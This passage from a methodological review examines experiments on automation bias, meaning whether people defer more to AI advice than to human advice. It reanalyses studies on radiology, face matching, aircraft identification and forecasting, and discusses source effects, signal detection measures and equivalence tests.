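Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure departures from the rational response directly, without a human adviser. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists had seen the AI's output for 50 example patients and read about its performance, so they had some basis for judging it. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

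For 68 of the radiologists, the researchers had readings of the same patients with and without the AI. They used these readings to estimate how much weight each source of information received:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own information)

The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its output should multiply those odds. A perfectly rational radiologist would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own information (d). Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, meaning too much weight on the AI relative to one's own information. They call the opposite "automation neglect".

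They found automation neglect, with a weight of b = 0.26 on the AI's evidence and d = 0.87 on the radiologist's own prior. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, and the AI's output is new evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The rational estimate is then 67%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights would say 34%, ignoring any constant in the model.

On average, the AI didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses, even though giving good advice too little weight should still be better than having no advice. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by a second error. The radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of disease, and the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. The radiologist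 should probably lower the estimate. But a radiologist who forgets about the overlap would raise it, counting the AI's 30% as fresh evidence of disease because it is well above 10%. In the experiment, AI help made diagnoses worse when the AI was uncertain and better when it was confident that the abnormality was absent.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that experts generally give AI too much weight, although the rational benchmark depends on the researchers' statistical model and on a "correct" diagnosis that they derived from the opinions of five specialists. It doesn't show that the neglect is specific to automation. Radiologists might also give a colleague's reading a weight of 0.26, and might also overlook that the colleague had seen the same image. If they gave the colleague only 0.15, they would still be giving the AI too little weight by the accuracy standard, but the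 comparative standard would count this as automation bias because they gave the AI more weight than the colleague.

People can also give an AI too much weight in some cases and too little in others. In the age-guessing experiment, participants who initially put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less gave an average estimate of 2.5%. When the AI's answer was "over 21", they raised their estimate to 32%. Given how often the AI was right, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) would have raised it to only about 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by about 8 percentage points, when Bayes' rule called for about 24. The large moves may have been more reasonable than they look, because participants were right only 62% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, and many in the first group were probably overconfident.

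### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

People can defer to AI at about the right average rate but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in how often people defer from errors in when they defer. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It then compares the person with two imaginary decision-makers, one who makes the best use of all the available information and one who has the same reliance level as the person but chooses the best cases in which to follow the AI.

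Take 100 disagreements in which the AI is right 60 times:

| Decision-maker | Times they follow the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Makes the best use of all information | 60 | 80 |
| Follows the AI 70 times, in the best cases | 70 | 78 |
| Real person | 70 | 66 |

The real person gets 14 fewer decisions right than the best possible decision-maker. Two of these are lost because the person follows the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 12 are lost because the person follows it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the most correct decisions that combining human and AI judgement could add, here 80 − 60 = 20, which gives a reliance loss of 0.10 and a discrimination loss of 0.60.

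The example resembles what Guo and colleagues found when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more than they ideally would have, as the original researchers suspected, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from failing to tell good advice from bad, so making them more sceptical of AI in general would hardly have helped. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that almost any reliance on their own judgement worsened their performance.

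*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the way AI advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. With the fullest presentation, people followed right advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8% with the simplest, and rejected wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. Because the AI was usually right, the share of all cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Researchers who examined only the wrong advice would have found that the fuller presentation made over-reliance worse, and would have missed this overall improvement.

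An "AI" label could make people follow both right and wrong advice more often. An experiment on this source effect that used only wrong advice would measure the harm but not the benefit.

### What each claim requires of an experiment

To claim that people defer to AI more than to humans, researchers need a comparison group that receives equivalent advice from humans, but they don't need to know how much deference would be ideal.

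To claim that people defer to AI too much, researchers need to know how accurate the AI is and how accurate participants are alone, but they don't need a human adviser for comparison. They also have to tell participants the AI's true accuracy, and the AI's error rate in the test cases has to match that figure. A study fails this requirement if it describes the AI as 85% accurate but uses only cases where the AI is wrong. To judge individual decisions, researchers can record each person's answer and confidence before showing the advice, because someone with good reason to be sure may be right to reject even a very accurate adviser.

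To show that people make an error specific to machines, an experiment has to show that they defer more to AI than to a human adviser without good reason. Suppose participants are right 70% of the time alone, and researchers truthfully tell them that their adviser, human or AI, is right 60% of the time. If participants switch to the human's answer in 20% of disagreements and to the AI's in 35%, and are no better at choosing when to switch with the AI, the extra 15 percentage points are hard to defend as good judgement. Participants might still believe that the AI is right more than 60% of the time, but that belief would go against the evidence unless they had reason to distrust the researchers.

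That last condition is hard to meet in label-only experiments, which usually give at least one group a false label. Researchers can avoid this by collecting answers from a real expert and a real AI and using only the cases in which the two agree. Both labels are then true, and the same accuracy figure applies to both advisers. But these cases may be unusual, and mistakes shared by the expert and the AI may be especially hard for participants to spot.

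## Measuring and testing the difference between the two groups

Once two groups have received matched advice, the simplest way to compare them is by overall agreement, the share of all decisions in which people end up agreeing with the adviser. This measure can easily hide the difference researchers are looking for.

### Why overall agreement is not enough

Suppose each adviser is right in half the cases. This table shows invented results for a human adviser and two possible results for an AI.

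| Adviser | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| AI, first possibility | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| AI, second possibility | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

In the first possibility, people follow the AI's mistakes 10 points more often than the human's and get fewer decisions right. Overall agreement is the same for both advisers, so a researcher who looked only at that column would find no source effect. In the second, overall agreement is 10 points higher for the AI. People follow both its right and its wrong advice more often, and their accuracy doesn't change.

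Researchers therefore need to include right and wrong advice from each source and calculate two source effects:

source effect on wrong advice = share following wrong AI advice − share following wrong human advice

source effect on right advice = share following right AI advice − share following right human advice

A claim of automation bias depends mainly on the effect for wrong advice, and the effect for right advice helps to explain it. If both effects are positive, people are more willing to follow the AI than a human adviser, whether the advice is right or wrong. If only the effect for wrong advice is positive, people are worse at catching the AI's mistakes than a human's.

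Overall agreement becomes less sensitive to how often people follow wrong advice as the adviser becomes more accurate. If an AI is right 92.5% of the time, a 10-point rise in following its wrong advice raises overall agreement by only 0.75 points.

### Judging first or seeing the advice at once

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. A real face-recognition model with that accuracy advised them. In the last experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. For another 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their own.

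The table covers only the pairs that the AI got wrong.

| | AI's answer visible from the start | Participant answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Made the AI's mistake before seeing its answer | not measurable | 26% |
| Changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one | not measurable | 12% |
| Final answer matched the AI's mistake | 28% | 38% |

In the other version, 26% of first answers matched the AI's mistake before anyone had seen it, so many of the people counted in the 28% would probably have been wrong anyway. The 28% alone therefore doesn't show that people followed more than a quarter of the AI's wrong advice.

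Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying the advice reduces automation bias. Comparing the 12% with the 28% supports this, but only the 28% includes people who would have made the mistake alone. Participants' final answers on the pairs the AI got wrong were significantly worse when they had to answer before seeing the advice. People who see an AI's answer only when it contradicts them may take it as a sign that they have made a mistake. The evidence is limited because the AI was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs that each participant judged in each version.

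The first answers also show that the AI's mistakes fell on harder pairs. Without advice, people were right on 89% of the pairs that the AI got right, but on only 74% of those it got wrong. An experiment that uses an AI's natural mistakes therefore compares right advice on easier cases with wrong advice on harder ones. This distorts any comparison between following right and wrong advice, but it doesn't distort the source effect if the human-advice group sees the same pairs with the same advice.

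People who would have made the mistake without advice also cancel out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, but they shrink the source effect. Suppose 26% of people would be wrong anyway, and wrong advice changes the minds of 20% of the rest if it comes from a human and 30% if it comes from an AI. The two groups' error rates then differ by 7.4 percentage points instead of 10. If researchers record people's answers before giving the advice, they can leave out those who were already wrong.

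Asking participants to answer before they see the advice can make them reluctant to change their answer, perhaps more so with one adviser than with the other. Many real systems show their recommendation immediately, so a difference between the AI and human groups measured after a first judgement may not apply to them. Researchers can check whether timing affects the difference by randomising when the advice appears as well as its source, which gives four groups.

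Letting people ask for advice can also make the two groups harder to compare. In an earlier experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer, and they did so in 27% of trials. They agreed with the AI more often than when its answer was always visible, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. If people ask an AI more readily than a person, the trials in which they ask will involve different kinds of cases in each group, so those trials alone would not give a fair comparison. Researchers could still compare how often each group asked and how often its final answers were right across all trials.

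### Nine conditions for identifying an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They varied the source of the advice, whether it was right, and how well prepared the adviser was. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.

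After most answers, participants saw a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was right or wrong at random. Each adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. These variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants saw no recommendation and could not change their answer. The wording for the two advisers was the same apart from the source.

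People changed their answers more often for the human when the advisers were described as fully trained, and more often for the AI when they were described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced analyst, who might make many human errors. As in Hou and Jung's experiments, whether the human or the AI had more influence depended on how the researchers described the advisers, so averaging over both descriptions would partly hide the effect of the advice's source.

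In the 2023 version of the paper, one regression seems to compare AI advice with a mixture of human advice and no advice. It covers 90,160 identifications, including about 10,000 in which nobody received advice or could change an answer. Its coefficient for AI advice is 0.045, or 4.5 more changed answers per 100, but this is not clear evidence of a source effect. If people had changed 23% of their answers with either adviser, the mixture alone would have produced a coefficient of about 0.04.

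Horowitz and Kahn focus on how reliance varies with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overestimate how well they understand it.

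This curve includes only trials with AI advice, and it combines changes towards right and wrong answers. People in the middle might also change their answers more often after advice from a human analyst. If so, the curve would describe openness to advice in general. The researchers collected about 40,000 identifications with human advice, so they could draw the same curve for those trials and compare the two.

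### Are West Point cadets less prone to automation bias?

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin used the same task in *What is Human in Judgment?*, with 236 cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted it as automation bias when someone changed an answer to match a wrong recommendation from the AI. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

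By this measure, the cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described the cadets as less than half as likely "to trust a mistaken chatbot".

These percentages seem to include all easy trials with AI advice, even those in which the AI was right and the error couldn't happen. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated that the advice misled 8.3% of the time for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The ratio between the groups is similar, but both rates are about twice the original percentages.

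Neither pair of figures includes the human analyst. Cadets may be less likely to follow a wrong AI because they understand AI better, or because they are less likely to follow anyone. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to compare the source effects in the two groups:

(AI − human) for civilians − (AI − human) for cadets

Statisticians call this an interaction because it measures whether the effect of the advice's source depends on being a cadet. The study doesn't report the interaction, but it does report how often each group changed answers after advice from each source.

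| | After AI advice | After human advice | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 12.1% | 11.1% | 1.0 points |
| Cadets | 6.5% | 6.1% | 0.4 points |
| Civilians minus cadets | 5.6 points | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |

Civilians changed their answers more often than cadets after AI advice, and the gap was almost as large after human advice. The difference between the two gaps (the interaction) is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.0 to 3.2 points if we treat every identification as independent. On this measure, most of the cadets' resistance to AI advice looks like resistance to advice in general, though a modest difference specific to AI remains possible.

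The table includes changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it can't settle the question about wrong advice. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often people followed the human analyst's mistakes, even though two of the nine conditions measured it. Suppose wrong human advice misled 17% of civilians and 8% of cadets. Both groups would then have almost no source effect, and the cadets would be harder to mislead regardless of the source. If it instead misled 10% of civilians and 8% of cadets, the civilians would have a source effect of about 8 points and the cadets almost none. That would be good evidence that cadets are less prone to a bias specific to machines.

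The rates in the table are uncertain for another reason. In the paper's summary statistics, civilians changed 23% of their answers and cadets 14%, about twice the rates in the comparison by source, and the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. If the true rates were all twice as high, the interaction would be 1.2 points, still small compared with the difference between the groups.

Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from any source. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. And because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, even a large interaction wouldn't show that its training was the cause.

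The researchers counted rejecting correct advice from the AI as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and reported it in about 45% of trials for both groups. That figure is hard to accept as it stands. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so participants would have had to reject around 90% of its correct recommendations. The count seems to include trials in which people's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. If so, it doesn't support the conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

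### Telling right advice from wrong

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports results for right and wrong advice separately for each source. In its online experiment, 295 people judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. A card beside each face gave a prediction, which one group thought came from an AI and the other thought came from humans. Each participant saw right predictions for 40 faces and wrong ones for the other 40. Which faces had wrong predictions varied between participants, so the wrong advice wasn't concentrated on harder faces.

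| | Agreed with right guidance (of 40) | Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | Total (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.5 | 17.9 | 48.4 |
| Human | 30.2 | 16.7 | 46.9 |
| Source effect | 0.3 (0.8 points) | 1.2 (3.0 points) | 1.5 (1.9 points) |

The difference in the total was not significant (p = .37, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the source had no effect). Most of the small gap came from cases where the guidance was wrong, which comparing only the totals would not have shown.

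Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it much more often when it was right. But someone who ignored the guidance would also agree with it more often when it was right if they were good at judging faces. The researchers compare their participants with people in an earlier study who had no guidance and were right 67% of the time. Those people would have agreed with 67% of the right guidance and 33% of the wrong guidance. The new participants agreed with 76% and 43%. The guidance therefore seems to have increased agreement by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, and the people who had it were no more accurate than those who didn't.

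Even this may be too generous, because average accuracy in the earlier study was 71% for the 80 faces the researchers selected. Against that baseline, correct guidance raised agreement by about 5 percentage points and incorrect guidance raised it by about 14.

Researchers can't rely on asking people how much they deferred to guidance. Participants who said they had always used it agreed with it for only 50 of the 80 faces on average.

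### Discriminability and criterion

In the invented table at the start of this section, people with the AI either became worse at telling right advice from wrong or became readier to follow all advice. Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, gives each of these its own measure. Let H be the share of right advice that people follow, and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then:

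d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Discriminability, d′, is zero if people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and increases as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion, c, is negative if they lean towards following advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it.

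In the invented table, d′ is 1.10 and c is −0.29 with the human adviser. In the first possible result for the AI, d′ falls to 0.52 and c hardly changes, so people are worse at spotting mistakes. In the second, d′ is 1.28 and c falls to −0.64, so people follow the AI more readily but are no worse at judging its advice. The source effect on wrong advice is 10 points in both cases, but a warning to be more sceptical would address only the second.

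Pearson and colleagues found an average d′ of 0.87 with AI guidance and 0.94 with human guidance. The c was −0.32 with AI guidance and −0.27 with human guidance. Neither difference was significant.

The negative c shows a tendency to agree with guidance, but they interpret it as a tendency to call faces real. They counted a hit when someone classified a face correctly after right guidance, and a false alarm when someone classified it incorrectly after wrong guidance. In both cases, the person agreed with the guidance. Someone who answered "real" for all 80 faces would have agreed with half of the right guidance and half of the wrong guidance, and would get a c of zero.

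This also changes how to interpret another of their results. Across both groups, people who said they generally trust others had a slightly more negative c. The researchers took this to mean that trusting people assume faces are real. The result is better evidence that trusting people follow advice more, which would be a reason for deference unrelated to machines.

### Testing whether attitudes matter only for AI

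In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who liked AI missed more of its errors, but the experiment had no human-advice group, so it couldn't show whether this was specific to AI. Pearson and colleagues included one. Participants with less negative attitudes to AI had a lower d′ when they received AI guidance (a slope of −0.19 for each point on a five-point scale, p = .008). The relationship was not significant among participants who received human guidance. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI "may be uniquely placed" to change how people make decisions.

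A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the groups differ. The slopes could be −0.19 and −0.11, with only the first far enough from zero to count as significant. To compare them, researchers can analyse both groups together:

d′ = constant + b₁ × source + b₂ × attitude + b₃ × (source × attitude) + error

Source is 1 for AI guidance and 0 for human guidance. The slope for attitude is b₂ in the human group and b₂ + b₃ in the AI group, so b₃ is the difference between them. If b₃ is clearly negative, the association between liking AI and poorer discrimination is stronger when the guidance comes from an AI.

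The article doesn't report this test, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The slope across both groups was −0.15 (standard error 0.05). It was −0.19 in the AI group, so it was probably about −0.11 in the human-advice group. The difference is about −0.08, with a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with an effect specific to AI, but also with the possibility that people who like AI do worse at this task whoever advises them.

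The researchers also contrast this result with their measure of trust in humans, which didn't predict d′ among people with human guidance. But the two questionnaires measure different things. The one on AI includes statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", while the one on humans covers whether people find it easy to trust others. Neither measures how good people think the adviser is at spotting computer-generated faces, and someone could find AI sinister but still expect it to be excellent at this.

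The comparison would be fairer if every participant answered the same question about both advisers, such as how many of 100 faces an AI and a person would each classify correctly. Participants also filled in the questionnaires after the task, so seeing the AI's guidance may have affected their answers about AI.

Testing for an interaction also requires a large sample. If half of the participants are cadets and half are civilians, detecting a difference between the two groups' source effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall source effect of the same size. An experiment just large enough to detect an overall source effect will therefore usually be too small to show which group has the larger one.

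### Showing that two advisers have the same influence

As with the first Dutch school-board study, a non-significant source effect doesn't show that the two advisers have the same influence. The averages and standard errors that Pearson and colleagues report give a source effect of 3.0 points on wrong guidance, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 6.8.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider too small to matter. Suppose they choose 5 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests:

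1. Can they reject the possibility that the true difference is −5 points or lower?
2. Can they reject the possibility that it is +5 points or higher?

Researchers conclude that the human and AI advisers are equivalent only if two one-sided tests show that the difference between the groups is above the lower limit of the equivalence margin and below the upper limit. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

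| Guidance in the face experiment | Source effect | 90% confidence interval | Inside ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 points | −1.3 to 2.8 | Yes |
| Wrong | 3.0 points | −0.2 to 6.2 | No |
| All | 1.9 points | −0.1 to 3.9 | Yes |

The researchers didn't run this test, and the margin is only an illustration. But with this margin, someone testing overall agreement could declare the two advisers equivalent, even though the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion when the advice is wrong.

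The right margin depends on how much harm the errors do. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a source effect of 5 percentage points on wrong advice changes 0.5% of all decisions, which may be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for diagnosing cancer. Smaller margins require many more participants. In an experiment like this one, researchers would need about 380 people for an 80% chance of showing equivalence on wrong advice within 5 points, if there were really no difference, and about 2,400 for a margin of 2 points.

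*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer security experiment that included equivalence tests. The participants, 57 master's students in computer science, each assessed eight reports on software flaws, adapted from real ones by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report included a recommendation to rate the likelihood of an attack as medium or high, either from "A. Milliband", an analyst with over 15 years of experience, or from "HackHunter", an established algorithm with high accuracy scores. In half of the reports, the researchers reversed the centre's rating.

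The students rated how biased the information and the recommendation seemed. Van Gerwen and colleagues compared these ratings using a margin from drug regulation, under which two treatments count as equivalent if each one's value is at least 80% of the other's. The ratings for the AI and the analyst passed both one-sided tests, so they counted as equivalent.

Although the students didn't see the AI as more biased, they overruled it more often. Their odds of disagreeing with a recommendation were 1.9 times as high when it came from the AI (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). The equivalence result therefore applies to perceived bias and doesn't show that the two advisers had the same influence.

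The experiment also does not show whether the extra disagreement was useful. The main analysis accounts for whether the recommendation matched the centre's rating, but it has no interaction term to test whether the effect of the source depended on that match. The students may have caught more of the AI's mistakes, rejected more of its good advice, or both.

The equivalence result is less secure than its tiny p-values suggest. The test appears to treat the eight ratings from each student as if they came from eight different people, which overstates the evidence. A margin of 80% also makes sense for the amount of a drug in the blood, where zero means none, but the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If one adviser's average is 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the other's can be as low as 2.0. If researchers number the same answers from 0 to 4, the average becomes 1.5 and the lower limit 1.2, so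 the permitted gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. Setting the margin as a percentage-point difference in how often people follow wrong advice avoids this problem.

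## What experiments with both kinds of adviser have found

The most direct medical test of automation bias is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which gave doctors the same wrong diagnoses, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Both groups accepted many of the wrong diagnoses, and the label made no significant difference.

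### Chest X-rays with two wrong diagnoses

Each doctor diagnosed eight patients using an X-ray, a short case history, and advice made up of written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field". For two of the eight patients, chosen at random for each doctor, the advice gave a wrong diagnosis supported by plausible findings.

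Doctors either accepted the suggested diagnosis or rejected it and gave their own. The researchers scored any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead. "Accuracy" after wrong advice is therefore the share of wrong advice that doctors rejected.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
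| Accepted wrong advice | about 50% | about 62% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

The paper reports the bottom two rows. It also reports the gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice, which were 40.1% for radiologists and 37.5% for the other doctors. The top two rows follow from these figures.

This null result is less precise than the sample size suggests. Each doctor saw two wrong diagnoses, which gave 530 responses to wrong advice. If we treat these responses as independent and assume about half came under each label, the 95% confidence interval for the source effect extends about 8 percentage points either side of the observed difference, or about 12 points within either group of doctors. The experiment would probably have detected a 20-point increase in acceptance of wrong diagnoses under the AI label, but it could easily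 have missed a 5-point increase.

Nobody in the study worked without advice, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure the effect of advice. Gaube and colleagues chose this design because they saw checking a suggested diagnosis as a different task from working one out from scratch, and because doctors can already ask colleagues for an opinion. Some cases also tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart, where doctors often miss disease even without bad advice. Still, it's hard to believe that half of the radiologists would have reached exactly these wrong diagnoses alone, so the advice probably had a large effect under both labels.

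The doctors also rated the advice on a seven-point scale that combined agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the adviser again. Radiologists scored the advice about half a point higher when they thought it came from Dr. Johnson, while the other doctors showed no significant difference. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the gap in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that some radiologists gave the answers they thought they should give. If the researchers had collected only the ratings, they would have found algorithm aversion among radiologists without learning that it didn't protect them from the AI's mistakes.

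### The same X-rays with only right advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) used the same materials with 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors. They had planned for 128 in each group. This time the advice was always right. Each doctor saw half of the X-rays with arrows pointing to the problem and half without. The analysis leaves out two of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and so had no problem to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

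Doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high with the AI label as with the human label (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). The differences in percentage points were modest, 4.2 for the non-radiologists and 3.2 for the radiologists, and neither was significant by itself.

The ratio of 2.1 applies only to X-rays without arrows, because the regression includes an interaction between the label and the arrows. With arrows, the ratio is 2.10 × 0.57, or about 1.2. Perhaps doctors who could see what the adviser was pointing at cared less about who the adviser was, although the interaction was not significant (p = .14).

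The arrows themselves raised accuracy by 5.7 points among non-radiologists and by a non-significant 3.4 points among radiologists. Non-radiologists with an AI label and arrows got 86.8% of cases right, almost as many as radiologists with a human label and no arrows (88.0%).

All the advice was right, so "more accurate" means "agreed more often", and a doctor who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. The experiment is evidence that doctors accept right advice more often when it is labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. The label would do harm in practice if doctors were equally keen to accept an AI's wrong advice, but this experiment can't show whether they would be.

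The first experiment found no such advantage for the AI label, even though most of its advice was right too. This may be because its participants could catch their adviser making mistakes. Gaube and colleagues compared how doctors in the two experiments rated right advice without arrows. Advice labelled human scored about 5.3 both times, while advice labelled AI scored 4.96 in the experiment with errors and 5.28 in the one without. They take this as a sign that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's. But the ratings came from different doctors two years apart, so the difference may have another cause.

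In the 2023 paper's regression, physicians' ratings of AI and human advice differed by 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that physicians rated AI advice more highly. Radiologists did feel more confident in their diagnoses, by 0.32 points, when an AI had supposedly suggested them.

### People trust a colleague more but don't follow one more

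*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) tested the "perfect automation schema", the theory that people expect machines to be flawless, so they trust them more than humans at first and lose that trust faster after an error. Earlier studies had supported the theory, but the human adviser in them was often a novice.

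The researchers ran three online experiments with 300 people each. Participants decided on loans, judged how much of a simulated X-ray looked malignant, or estimated how reactive the chemicals in a container were. Their adviser was an AI, a conventional decision support system with fixed rules, or an experienced colleague, and they read that it was more than 90% reliable. For half of the participants, the seventh of ten recommendations was obviously wrong. For example, it recommended a full loan for someone with no job and large debts.

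| | Human colleague | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, loans (0–100) | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Trust, X-rays (0–100) | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Trust, chemical plant (0–100) | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| Willing to be judged by it, loans (1–7) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Willing to be judged by it, X-rays (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Willing to be judged by it, chemical plant (1–7) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

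People trusted the colleague most in every task, whether or not they had seen a mistake. They also thought the colleague took more responsibility for the advice (5.1 out of 7 in the loan task, compared with 3.7 for the AI). But when the researchers asked participants who should judge them, they tended to prefer a machine, perhaps because they expected it to be impartial. The same person can therefore give opposite answers to a question about "trust in AI", depending on whether they imagine being advised by the AI or judged by it.

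In the loan task, however, people's final decisions differed from the recommendation by about the same amount for all three advisers. An obvious mistake increased that difference by about half, regardless of which adviser had made it. As with the radiologists, there was no detectable difference in how people used their advisers, despite a clear difference in what they said about them.

Rieger and colleagues excluded the people who matter most for automation bias, those who exactly followed the obviously wrong recommendation, because the researchers couldn't tell overtrust from inattention. This removed 19, 32 and 26 people from the three experiments, or 77 of the 450 who received bad advice. All 77 had made a clear commission error, but the article doesn't break them down by adviser. If 40 of them had been advised by the AI and 15 by the colleague, the error rates would be about 27% and 10%,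 a large source effect in a study whose trust scores favour humans. The raw data are public, so someone could check the actual split.

### A forecasting game with two kinds of AI

The result of comparing advice sources can depend heavily on the statistical analysis. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play city managers as part of a university course. Participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme, saw a recommendation, and forecast again. The recommendation was attributed to "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system) in two rounds, "personal AI" (an outside assistant) in two, and a human expert in two, but the researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

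| Adviser | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The first column suggests that people relied most on enterprise AI, while the second puts the human expert on top. Both use the same forecasts. The fitted weight is the single number that best predicts everyone's final forecasts, and rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast dominate it. Suppose someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 units away, and 60 units towards advice that is 100 units away. Their weights are 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, but the fitted weight is:

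(10 × 2 + 100 × 60) / (10² + 100²) = 0.60

Neither ordering is reliable. The intervals for the fitted weights overlap almost completely, and the difference between enterprise AI and the human expert in the second column was not significant (p = .18). All participants also saw the advisers in the same order, with different tasks for each, so an easier task could produce the same pattern. Liu and Sinchaisri acknowledge that the comparison doesn't identify an effect of the source label.

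Even taken at face value, the first column would be weak support for conclusions about AI in general, because enterprise AI beat personal AI by exactly as much as it beat the human.

### What the meta-analyses measure

Three recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover reactions to AI and humans. The first two report Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviations. Positive values favour AI.

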